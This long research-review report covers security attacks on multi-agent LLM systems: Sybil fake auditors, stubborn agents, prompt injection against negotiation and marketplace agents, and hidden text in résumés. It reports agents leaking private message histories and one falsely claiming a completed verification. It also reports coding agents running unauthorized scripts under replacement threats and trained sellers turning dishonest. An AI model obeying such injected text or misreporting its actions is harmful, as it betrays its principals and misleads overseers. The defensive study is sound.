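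Another test used a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several independent participants. The attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. Each account contacted the same agents about a fake audit, using different wording. Each also named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm the story, so an agent that checked with them would still be asking the attacker.

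Many agents complied. One heard from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, along with a summary, timestamps and message counts for the conversations. A second worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, which could affect its behaviour long after the supposed audit. One agent reported that it had completed the verification, though the system logs had no record of this.

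Other agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another described the approach as social engineering by consensus. Both had noticed that agreement among three accounts did not show who ran them. Microsoft does not report how many agents complied or refused.

A few agents also began to warn the others unprompted. One regularly posted about suspicious content on the platform, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data. Agents discussed the attacks on the forum, and one turned the discussion into the privacy manifesto that others later echoed when they refused. Some new agents picked up these norms before facing any attack.

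This is encouraging, but the norms spread much as the false accusation did, through agents reading a popular post and repeating it. An attacker who can make a false claim popular could presumably do the same with a bad security rule. Microsoft also had no comparison group of agents that had not seen the manifesto, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from the norms.

### How one stubborn agent moves a network

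Those attacks relied on invented evidence or false identities. A simpler attack is to join the discussion openly, take a position and never change it. The researcher Samira Abedini compares such an agent to a neighbour who keeps insisting that you make noise at night (idw, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, a September 2026 press release from the German research centre CISPA). The other neighbours disagree at first, but he may win them over, depending on how well connected he is and how willing they are to change their minds.

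The research behind the press release is a March paper, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026). It applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. An agent's opinion is the probability it gives to each possible answer. After each round of messages, the agent's new opinion is a weighted average of three things:

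new opinion = *γs* + (1 − *γ*)*αb* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*)*p*

Here *s* is the agent's starting opinion, *b* is its current opinion, and *p* is the average opinion of the agents it listens to, weighted by how much attention it pays to each. The number *γ* measures how firmly the agent holds to its starting opinion, and *α* measures how slowly it moves away from its current one. Both lie between 0 and 1.

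If an agent with *γ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.5 starts out 80% confident in the right answer and its peers average 40%, its confidence after one round is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.64. Its confidence moves only part of the way towards the peer average.

If the honest agents have no lasting attachment to their starting views (*γ* = 0), a single agent that never changes its opinion will bring every agent connected to it, directly or through others, to that opinion. The honest agents keep averaging opinions, and theirs stop changing only when they match the attacker's. The attacker needs no special ability or reputation. If the others give its opinion little weight, they still converge on it, but more slowly.

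When honest agents do keep some attachment to their starting views, the group settles on a compromise. Abedini and colleagues combine *γ* and *α* into a single measure of how far peers can pull an agent in the long run:

*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − *α* + *γα*)

For the agent above, *ψ* is two-thirds. Its final opinion is one-third its own starting view and two-thirds whatever its peers settle on.

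The attacker's influence then depends on his position. Suppose there are six agents with *ψ* = 2/3, one of them the attacker, and an agent with five peers gives each a fifth of its attention. If all six had equal influence, each agent's starting view would make up 17% of the group's average final opinion. The attacker's makes up 72% if he is an orchestrator through which all messages pass, 40% if everyone talks to everyone, and 29% if he is an ordinary member who can reach the others only through an honest orchestrator.

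Adding honest agents reduces the attacker's share of influence towards zero in the last two arrangements, provided that he gets no more attention than anyone else. It helps much less against a hostile orchestrator, whose share never falls below *ψ* because each new agent hears only from him. In the group where everyone talks to everyone, the attacker can try to attract more attention, for instance by sounding more certain. With six agents and *ψ* = 2/3, he needs a third of each honest agent's attention to outweigh all the others combined.

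Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of four to eight agents spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. On questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker, the researchers measured how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% when everyone talked to everyone and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

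The order matches the theory. The formula also explained 85 to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated opinions, with the poorest fit for the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B. When the researchers fitted it to the discussion up to round 7, it explained 77 to 97% of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. This is a good result for such a simple rule, since the agents were exchanging arguments in ordinary language and had not been given the equation. But the values of *γ* and *α* are estimated from discussions that have already begun, so an operator has to run a new group before using the formula to predict its behavior.

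Making honest agents more stubborn limits the attack, but it also makes them resist good arguments. If one of them is mistaken, it can pull the group towards its error.

Abedini and colleagues therefore tried giving less weight to agents that had performed badly. In one version, the system's owner scored each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers and told the others how much to trust it. This worked well against an attacker who gave wrong answers from the start, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5 mini from 19% to 2%. But an attacker who answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began to lie gained the trust of the other agents, which had been told to follow trusted peers. This attacker succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 95% on GPT-OSS-120B, far more often than with no defence at all.

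Continuing to check agents on a random fifth of the questions brought those rates down to 35% and 15%, still above the 19% and 9% without any defence. Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B, however, did better than with no defence. The checks also require questions whose answers the owner already knows. An attacker who lies only about the one contract he cares about might never fail a check. Abedini and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

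### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Computer scientists now call a participant that may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different people, a Byzantine fault. Lamport and colleagues proved that without signatures, *n* participants can be sure of reaching agreement despite *f* such faults only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Four participants can therefore tolerate one fault, and seven can tolerate two.

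Three participants cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them is dishonest. Suppose agent A tells B and C whether to accept a bid, and B and C then tell each other what they heard. B heard "accept" from A, but C reports having heard "reject". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. B must follow A's instruction if A is honest, so it has to accept in both cases. By the same reasoning, C has to reject if it heard "reject" from A, so a dishonest A can make B accept the bid and C reject it.

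With a fourth agent, D, each of the three recipients can take the majority of the message it received from A and the two messages the other recipients report. If A is honest, at most one report is false, and the other two messages outvote it. If A is the liar, B, C and D report honestly, so they see the same three messages and reach the same conclusion.

If participants sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, C can no longer misreport what A sent. Lamport and colleagues showed that honest participants can then agree despite any number of traitors. The problem also changes if one trusted program collects and counts all the votes, but the attacker can then target that single program, much like the hub in a network of stubborn agents.

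Agreement in this sense means only that the honest participants all reach the same decision, which may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a "bad plan", but said that this was hard to define and did not try to do so. They suggested a majority vote, reasoning that a few traitors could change the outcome only if the loyal participants were almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad.

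That reasoning works for generals choosing between two defensible plans, but not for a question with a right answer. In the five-voter example, the bound allows for one hostile agent. A Byzantine protocol could ensure that the four honest agents all count the same five votes, but the majority would still be wrong 18% of the time.

The bound also assumes that participants are who they appear to be and that whoever receives a message knows who sent it. If accounts are free, an attacker can choose *f* by creating as many as he wants. A network of 100 honest agents no longer meets the condition once he adds 50 accounts, because 150 participants can tolerate at most 49 faults.

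*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which introduced the term, showed that this problem has no practical solution in a large open network without a central authority to vouch for identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve it, because if a network admits anyone with *q* endorsements, an attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can endorse as many new ones as he likes. The three false auditors on Microsoft's platform used the same trick on a small scale.

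Correlated errors defeat the guarantee even when every identity is real. The bound allows for a fixed number of faults but doesn't account for how likely they are to occur together. If seven agents run on the same model and one document misleads them all, the number of faults goes from zero to seven at once. Chu adds that the number can grow while a system runs, as an attack spreads from agent to agent. Chu also notes that the classical theory assumes predictable behaviour that others can verify, whereas an honest language model may answer the same question differently on different days. A strange answer is therefore weak evidence of an attack. For this reason, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes between reliable, faulty and adversarial agents.

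Agents that simply talk to one another do not follow a Byzantine protocol either, and they may fail to agree even without an attacker. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers that members had initially proposed. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without attackers ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Merely telling the Qwen3-14B agents that hostile members might be present reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

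When Berdoz and colleagues added real attackers to a group of eight honest agents, the group usually deadlocked and rarely settled on an invalid number. Both models are small and each configuration was run only 25 times, so stronger models may well do better. Still, an attacker who benefits from delay, such as a supplier whose contract continues until the department chooses a new one, may find it easier to block a decision than to change it.

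However, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents often reached the right answer with six malicious members, far more than the classical limit of two. The paper attributes this to the agents' ability to recognise errors in what others tell them. This is possible in principle because an agent that can check an answer itself, such as a sum, doesn't need to rely on a vote.

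However, the experiment provides little evidence about a determined attacker, because the "malicious" agents were evidently right much of the time. On the mathematics questions, 63 to 71% of the agents' initial answers were right. If six of the seven agents had consistently answered wrongly, that figure could not have exceeded 14%. The experiment also used only ten questions per task, which the researchers had chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones often did not. The agents came from pairs of stronger and weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo.

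A system for hospitals shows how a Byzantine guarantee can be mistaken for a guarantee of truth. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System for Healthcare* (Chadderwala, December 2025) describes four agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that handle diagnosis, treatment planning, emergencies and data analysis. They use a gossip protocol, in which each agent forwards a message to a couple of randomly chosen peers, who do the same until everyone has it. The agents then vote, and the system accepts the message if at least three of the four approve, which follows the classical formula for tolerating one faulty agent. The agents' identities are registered in advance, which protects against Sybil attacks as long as the registration is sound.

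Chadderwala reports that the system accepted all 100 valid test messages and rejected all 50 that had invalid signatures, expired timestamps or badly formed content. But an agent votes only on those features. For a diagnosis, it checks that the message is less than five minutes old and includes a patient number, a diagnosis, a doctor's number and a confidence level between 0 and 1. It doesn't check whether the patient has the disease. A false diagnosis in the correct format would pass with four votes out of four, and no test included one. Even if the agents did assess the diagnosis, they might all be reading the same corrupted patient record.

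The paper claims this accuracy with up to 33% of agents faulty, although one faulty agent in four is only 25%. The tests also injected faulty messages and did not include a hostile agent that votes. The signatures are weak as well. Each is a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the message without a secret key. It would reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who changed the diagnosis could compute a new hash. A proper digital signature would stop the attacker from altering another agent's message, but it would not stop a compromised diagnostic agent from signing its own false diagnosis.

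## What can a hostile counterpart do to a negotiation agent?

A negotiating agent has to read and answer messages from an opponent who gains when it does badly, and it can't ignore the opponent without giving up the deal. The opponent is also the only other participant, so the company using the agent can't hope for an honest majority, as it could in a vote or a debate. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

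A seller's reservation price is the lowest price at which it prefers a deal to walking away, and a buyer's is the highest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2. Both gain from any price in between, a range called the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's reservation price were above the buyer's, there would be no such zone and both should walk away.

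If the seller's minimum is *m*, the buyer's maximum is *M* and the agreed price is *p*, the seller gains *p* − *m* and the buyer gains *M* − *p*. Together they gain *M* − *m*, which economists call the surplus. The price cancels out, so it affects only how they divide the surplus. At $1.50, the buyer and seller of the rice gain 50 cents each, while at $1.05 the buyer gains 95 cents and the seller gains 5.

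Usually neither side in a negotiation knows the other's limit, which protects both. A buyer who knew that the seller would accept $1 would have little reason to offer $1.50. A hostile counterpart may therefore try to extract the agent's limit and then push the price to it. It may also try to induce a bad deal, in which the agent accepts a price beyond its limit, or distort the market in which the agent compares offers, so that the agent never seriously considers a better one. The first two attacks happen inside a conversation, but an attacker can distort the market before the agent has written to anyone.

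### Where hard bargaining ends

A supplier who opens with a high price, concedes slowly and threatens to leave may cost the department money without attacking its agent. Yang and colleagues count a bad outcome as a security failure only if it violates a property stated in advance. The department might require its agent to keep its price limit secret, never agree to a price beyond that limit, and consider every offer received before a deadline. If none of these requirements is violated, a supplier who gets an excellent price has bargained well but has not caused a security failure.

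Lies are harder to classify as attacks. People routinely bluff about their own limits in negotiations, and so do language models, so counting such bluffs as attacks would make nearly every capable negotiating agent an attacker. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and had another model rate how honest they were about their reservation prices, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Agents that knew more than their opponents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They seldom lied outright, but they often made misleading claims or withheld information. In one trial, an Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

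A false claim about the outside world, such as an invented legal cap on prices or health scare at a competitor, is closer to fraud, because the agent may believe it and revise its estimate of what the goods are worth. Prompt injection is the clearest case of an attack, because the injected text is disguised as an instruction from someone the agent should obey and gives no reason to accept a price.

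### Extracting a private limit

The largest test of extraction came from an online competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025, as Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The 253 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. In a round-robin tournament, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The results, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2026, cover more than 180,000 negotiations. The researchers scored how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, and how satisfied the other agent was.

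One agent, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for the offers they planned to make, including the final one, and falsely promised that the answer would stay private. Inject+Voss then negotiated as usual, but without having to guess how far the opponent could move. When an opponent proposed worse terms than it had already disclosed, Inject+Voss asked an open question that pushed it to reconsider, a technique taken from the negotiation author Chris Voss.

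Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for its opponents' satisfaction. The overall ranking took both into account, so the low satisfaction scores kept it from winning. That penalty may not deter a real attacker. Each negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, and a supplier who expects to sell to the department only once has little reason to care whether the department's agent was satisfied.

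Openly ruthless agents fared worse. MIT Sloan describes one that was told to win at any cost, and its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to claim any value. An aggressive negotiator takes this risk because he doesn't know how much the other side will tolerate, but someone who has extracted the worst terms the other side will accept can demand exactly those.

Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible. It reached deals, claimed value and left its opponents satisfied. It also collected private information, but its opponents disclosed this in ordinary conversation, without mistaking a rival's message for an instruction. By the standard above, this is skilful bargaining. However, a department that wants to keep its limit secret has to worry about both agents, because the limit is just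 as useful to the supplier when it is revealed in friendly conversation.

The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away limits before it made an offer. It was also instructed to hide this reasoning from the other side. Its win is consistent with the idea that secrecy helps, but the researchers did not systematically test attacks such as injection or defences against them, so the competition doesn't show how much secrecy contributed.

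#### Does knowing the limit help?

Knowing the other side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept, helps a language model less than one might expect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had buyer and seller agents bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's.

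The informed agent got between 28% and 42% of the surplus with every model and in either role, although theory predicts that it would take most of it. With Sonnet 4.6, for example, an informed seller got 29% and its uninformed buyer 70%, and the rest was lost to failed negotiations.

The opening offers may explain this. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agents opened with a demand that their opponents could not accept without a loss. Informed agents, which knew the opponent's limit, did so in only 5 to 7% of trials. They also conceded more. Perhaps they knew that a deal was possible and settled for getting one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2026 by Cosentino and colleagues, that models form accurate pictures of their opponents but fail to use them to win concessions.

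An attacker who extracts a limit and then lets an ordinary model do the bargaining may therefore gain little. Inject+Voss did well because its instructions also covered how to use the information. An attacker could also have a few lines of code choose the offers and the model write only the messages. The experiment is reassuring about accidental leaks between two standard agents, but much less so about deliberate extraction. It also tested each model only against itself.

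There is little recent evidence on whether injected instructions still make negotiating agents disclose their limits, and the nearest comes from coding agents. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study, reported in November, in which cheap coding models leaked secret access tokens to other agents that offered to help them finish stalled tasks. The agents also ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being threatened with replacement if they failed. Trading a secret for help is a kind of bargain, but a negotiating agent may be more guarded because, unlike a coding agent, it faces an opposing party.

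### Talking an agent into a loss

Microsoft's 2026 test of bad deals used arguments that most people would laugh at. Huang, Payne and colleagues, in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and had it turn each into about 12 negotiating strategies, for a total of around 30,000. The articles ranged from game theory to Soviet history. Some strategies cited treaties that don't exist, some invented emergencies that would soon make the goods worthless, and others claimed that a technical fault prevented the buyer from paying more. The researchers chose this method because a model without the articles kept producing familiar tactics. (It is also a way of testing a system before an attacker does.)

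A buyer running on GPT-5 then used the strategies against a seller with ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4, while the buyer valued each at $8 and had $30 to spend. They had five turns to agree. Huang and colleagues counted a loss when the seller accepted less than $4 per bean, since it would have done better to keep the beans.

Sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, and those on GPT-5 in 0.5%. Sellers on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, took a loss in 17.1%, and some of them gave up nearly everything they had. Both larger models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

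When neither side used a special strategy, GPT-5 buyers and sellers completed 1,000 negotiations and never settled outside the zone of possible agreement. That result is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3%, so the strategies probably did raise GPT-5's rate, though perhaps not by much. Huang and colleagues give no such baseline for the other two models, so Qwen3-4B might sometimes sell at a loss even to a buyer with no strategy.

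Huang and colleagues suggest that the odd arguments work because safety training concentrates on manipulation that works on people. In their view, a model has learned to recognise a low opening offer or an appeal to authority, but it hasn't learned how to respond to an absurd argument and tends to go along with it. They report that models resisted the familiar tactics but don't give a loss rate for them, so their figures can't show that oddness matters more than trying many different arguments.

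Huang and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from outside the laboratory. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss, using invented business reasons and forged documents that a human shopkeeper might well have ignored.

A low average loss rate can hide a few strategies that nearly always work, as it can with messages that spread among copies of one model. A 0.5% loss rate over 30,000 strategies could come from 150 that succeed every time. A company would then do better to look for strategies that succeed repeatedly than to rely on the average.

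Training can also produce a seller that pushes buyers into a loss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to sell by rewarding it only for its own profit. One version of the trained seller got untrained buyers to pay more, on average, than their reservation price. Training also made the seller less honest, although nothing in the reward encouraged dishonesty. In one condition, a trained seller closed a deal in 63% of negotiations, but in only 2.5% when the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices. High offers set the price, but the messages seem to have kept buyers from walking away.

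The buyers in this experiment were models as small as the seller, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might have refused. But the seller's principal need not intend an attack. A company could train an agent to maximise profit, deploy it and find out only from complaints that it had been misleading customers.

### What a price floor can and cannot prevent

A seller can guard against losses by having ordinary software check every deal before it takes effect. In the coffee example, suppose the buyer persuades the seller to sell all ten beans for $30. The seller values them at $40, so it loses $10, while the buyer gets beans it values at $80. Software that enforced a minimum price of $4 per bean would reject the deal, however persuasive the buyer had been. The same kind of check can enforce a maximum price for a purchasing agent.

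The check has to cover the whole deal. If the software looks only at the price per bean, the buyer may still push the real price below $4 by asking for free delivery or a refund on half the order. A floor written into the model's instructions is weaker still, because the model may fail to follow it and a counterpart may get the model to reveal it.

Even a perfectly enforced price floor doesn't determine how the buyer and seller split the surplus. If the buyer learns that the floor is $4, it can offer $4.01. At that price, it can buy seven beans with its $30.

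| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten beans for $30 in total | −$10.00 | $50.00 |
| Seven beans at $4.01 each | $0.07 | $27.93 |
| Five beans at $6.00 each | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The software would approve the sale at $4.01, which would give the buyer 99.75% of the surplus. The seller would get $1.99 less than at $6, the price halfway between the two limits.

A buyer who knows the seller's floor can cost the seller more than the occasional disastrous deal does. If a seller normally gains $10 and has a 0.5% chance of losing $10 instead, the risk costs it 10 cents per negotiation on average. The buyer who knows the floor can cost it $9.93 every time. Microsoft's loss rate would not include these sales, because a sale at $4.01 counts as a success for both sides.

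One way to protect the floor is to store it in the software and give the model only a target price, such as $6. An injected instruction could then extract the target but not the floor. A buyer might still find the floor by raising its offers in small steps until the software stopped rejecting them, and it could spread those steps across several accounts. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

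#### How much can a buyer take without breaking the floor?

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues built a seller with a floor of this kind in April. Their software intercepted any reply that would have committed the seller to a price below its cost. They then trained a buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, on about 800 real products. The buyer was rewarded for the share of the surplus it captured and penalized for exceeding its budget.

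The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but it couldn't defend them well, so the seller walked away without a deal. It then raised its opening offers, and lowered them again once it had become better at keeping the seller talking. In one negotiation, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and agreed to pay the full $56. After training, it opened at $10 and settled at $30.

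On products it had not seen before, the trained buyer reached a deal in 92% of negotiations and took 84% of the surplus on those deals. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort reached deals equally often but took only 44%. In the coffee example, 84% would mean a price of about $4.64 per bean. The trained buyer did not steal the seller's limit or inject any instructions, and no deal was priced below the seller's floor.

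By the standard above, this is hard bargaining, and a supplier could do it to the purchasing department on a modest budget. The trained model was much smaller than several of the models it beat, and its advantage carried over to a seller running on GPT-5.4. Against that seller, it scored 0.41, while a buyer running on GPT-5.4 scored 0.18. A score of 1 means taking the whole surplus, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. The trained model reached a deal less often, in 75% of negotiations instead of 91%.

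Liu and colleagues also tested the buyers against hostile sellers. Some sellers begged desperately for a higher price, some insulted and threatened the buyer, and others praised their own position and refused to concede. The table shows the share of the surplus that two buyers kept on completed deals.

| Seller's behaviour | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | Trained Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 84% |
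| Begging | 42% | 70% |
| Insulting | 14% | 50% |
| Unyielding | 2% | 13% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of ordinary models against begging sellers to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4's share fell by only two percentage points when sellers begged, from a level that was already low. Its share fell much more when sellers were insulting. The insults themselves may not have caused this drop, because an aggressive seller may also have made smaller concessions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to hold the seller's prices constant and change only its tone.

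Stubbornness was the most effective of the three. As in a group discussion, an agent that never moves can pull a more flexible one almost all the way to its position. The unyielding seller left GPT-5.4 with 2% of the surplus on the deals it made. A budget check would not have helped, since GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget in the neutral test, where the seller had no instructions to apply pressure. Weaker models did need such a check. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than its budget in 16% of the neutral negotiations.

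A buyer's best protection against a stubborn supplier is usually the option to buy from another, because its agent then doesn't have to pay its maximum price to any one of them. The tests above mostly involve two agents that can deal only with each other, so they probably overstate how much a stubborn supplier could gain in a competitive market.

An agent can bargain well against normal opponents and still obey a planted instruction, so general tests of bargaining skill are not enough to show that it can withstand a hostile counterpart. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark released in February that sets models against one another, puts leading agents at the level of MBA negotiators. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a newer comparison of five leading models, announced on 5 December, but the announcement does not name the models or the winner.

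In supply-chain bargaining, the parties negotiate quantities as well as prices. Interlake Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* describes an experiment in which language models replaced the suppliers and retailers from an earlier study of people. The models bargained in groups of three suppliers and three retailers, with costs and prices that changed between negotiations, and they tended to accept less profitable deals. The experiment compared models with people and did not include an attacker. But a purchasing agent that accepts poor deals is easier for a hostile supplier to exploit, and a price limit alone would not stop the agent from ordering too much.

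### Distorting the market

An agent that compares many suppliers depends on what each one writes about itself and when its offer arrives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market to study this. Customers' agents search a catalogue, write to businesses and pay, while businesses' agents answer questions and make proposals. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

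Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. If a purchase included everything, the customer gained the value of the order, set at twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If anything was missing, the order was worth nothing and the customer lost the full price. An attacker could therefore harm a customer by selling the wrong thing at a fair price, which a price ceiling enforced in code would not prevent.

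When the researchers gave each customer's agent in the market the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The researchers then tested an honest control and five conditions in which one business manipulated its description.

| Condition | What the business added to its description |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Authority | False awards and certificates |
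| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Loss aversion | Frightening claims about competitors |
| Basic prompt injection | Text posing as a system instruction to choose this business |
| Strong prompt injection | Text posing as an emergency notice, with false accusations against rivals |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. False awards and invented reviews, which contain no hidden instructions, also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

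The strong injection lets an attacker win a sale without negotiating. The customer's agent reads false accusations against the rivals in one business's description, never writes to those rivals, and so never receives their offers. The rivals lose a customer, and their logs contain no message that explains why. Even if the customer's agent negotiates well with the one business left, it lacks the leverage that other offers would have given it.

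#### The advantage of answering first

Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness, which it shared with every model that Bansal and colleagues tested. The models favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. It was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of about 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

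A business can therefore profit from this weakness without making a false statement. Suppose three suppliers would quote the purchasing department $5, $5.50 and $6 for the same part, and the $6 supplier's automated agent answers within a second. If the department's agent accepts the first proposal within its limit, the department pays 20% more than it had to. The negotiation log would show a prompt reply and a price within the limit.

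Whether this counts as an attack depends on what the department asked for. Answering quickly is good service, and taking the first of several equally good offers costs the customer nothing. The selection rates measure how much speed influences the agent's choice, but not how much money customers lose as a result. The department has a security problem if it required its agent to compare all offers and a supplier answered quickly to prevent that comparison.

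When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and by 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses filled up the agents' context and sent their proposals early.

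This gives an attacker a reason to flood the catalogue. *Agentic markets* argues that AI makes it cheap to create new product variants, so sellers may enter a market with many low-quality listings just to catch agents that take the first acceptable offer. This is a commercial version of a Sybil attack, except that each false participant only has to look like a plausible product. Bansal and colleagues did not test deliberate flooding, but their results suggest that even a large number of honest listings can do considerable damage.

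All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may compare offers more patiently. But the businesses in the simulation did not learn from experience, while real suppliers would soon notice that fast replies win orders and would adapt.

The department can remove much of the reward for speed by holding all quotations until a deadline and then showing them to its agent together. Their order in the list may matter less than their order of arrival. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different positions, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them almost evenly, although Qwen3-4B picked the third one 57 to 67% of the time. A good supplier may withdraw its offer before the deadline, however, and waiting does nothing about false reviews in the quotations.

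## How can an automated hiring pipeline be manipulated?

A job application, like a supplier's quotation, is written by someone who wants to win, and its first reader can check very little of it. Suppose the manufacturer advertises for an engineer and 500 people apply. One program extracts the text from each résumé, a language model compares that text with the job requirements, and the system ranks the applicants. A chatbot interviews the top 20, and a manager reads the results and makes an offer. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to filter or rank applications.

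The pipeline is a chain of dependencies, which an analyst could draw as a graph, and each stage has its own possible attackers.

| Stage | Who supplies the input | Who relies on the output | Who could attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The applicant, or a résumé service | The parsing software | An applicant, an impostor, or a rival who floods the employer with invented applications |
| Parsing | The applicant's file | The screening model | An applicant who hides text in the file |
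| Screening | The parsing software and the employer's job requirements | The ranking step | An applicant, or anyone who can forge a request from the system's administrator |
| Ranking | The screening model, for all applicants | The recruiter, who reads from the top | An applicant who wants to overtake rivals |
| Interview | The candidate's answers, voice and video | The hiring manager | An impostor, or an intruder at the company that runs the chatbot |
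| Decision | All the earlier stages | The employer and the applicants | Anyone who influenced an earlier stage |

An applicant can push rivals down a ranking without access to their applications, because moving up one place moves someone else down. The hiring manager depends on all the earlier stages but sees only the people who got through them, so the manager won't notice if the screening model wrongly rejects a good engineer.

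### Text that only the software reads

A person reviewing a PDF résumé sees the page, while software extracts the text from the file. An applicant can hide text from the reviewer by writing it in white on a white background, shrinking it to one point or less, or placing it beyond the edge of the page. *ResumeShield* (2026) explains that for this to work, the software must extract the hidden text and the reviewer must not see it.

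Some hidden text tells the model how to rate the candidate. Other hidden text lists skills, describes an invented job or copies the employer's own requirements. These claims mislead the model, which counts them as qualifications, and no human reader will question them because they are hidden.

*ResumeShield* attributes the vulnerability to candidates' text reaching the model as instructions, and its defence separates the two. This should help against hidden instructions, but it can't do much about a misleading degree hidden in a résumé, because the model would still read it as one of the candidate's claims.

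### How common is hidden text?

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) was the first large field measurement of such attacks. The researchers searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform that took part in the research. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

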